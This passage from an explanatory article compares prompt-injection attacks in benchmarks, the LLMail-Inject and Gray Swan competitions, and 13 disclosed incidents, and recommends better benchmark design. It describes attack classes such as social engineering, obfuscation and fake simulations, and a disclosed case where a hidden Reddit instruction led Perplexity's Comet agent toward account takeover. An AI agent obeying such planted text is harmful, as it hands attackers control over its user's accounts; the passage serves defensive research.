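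The mix of benchmarks matters more for social engineering. One benchmark, ASB, supplies 2,000 of the 4,663 texts by combining five templates with 400 tool names, and almost none of its texts use social engineering. Without ASB, the share of benchmark texts that use social engineering rises from 29% to about 52%, much closer to the competition's 67%. The share that use obfuscation also rises, but only to about 9%, so the difference from the competition remains large.

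The competition figures describe all the attacks people tried, and only 1.4% of the distinct submissions achieved their objective. A class could be common because it is effective, or because participants kept trying it without success. The sample also over-represents submissions that got the assistant to use its email tool. LLMail-Inject is a single competition with one kind of assistant, and participants facing a system without text filters might have had less reason to disguise their attacks.

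The disclosed incidents look more like the benchmarks, at least for obfuscation. Only one of the 13 used obfuscation in its original form, although researchers documented a disguised variant of another. Several attacks were clever mainly in how they delivered the text. In August 2025, the browser company Brave disclosed an attack on Perplexity's Comet browser that used a plain instruction behind a spoiler tag on Reddit. The tag hid the instruction from people, but the browser's AI agent still read it. Brave's researchers showed that such an attack could take over a user's account.

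Thirteen incidents are too few to establish what criminals usually do, and security researchers disclosed them, often after building the attacks themselves. But the incidents suggest that frequency is a poor measure of danger. A plain instruction, the least sophisticated type of attack in the table, was enough to take over an account.

Damianakis and Psounis recommend that benchmarks include several examples of every class, with extra examples of the rarer ones, and a round in which attackers can respond to a live defence. Four commonly used benchmarks for agent defences contain no scenario framing, even though the most widely effective template in Gray Swan's competition was a fake simulation. A company testing an assistant like Maria's would also need to vary the delivery, for example by hiding the same plain order in an email, an attachment and a web page.
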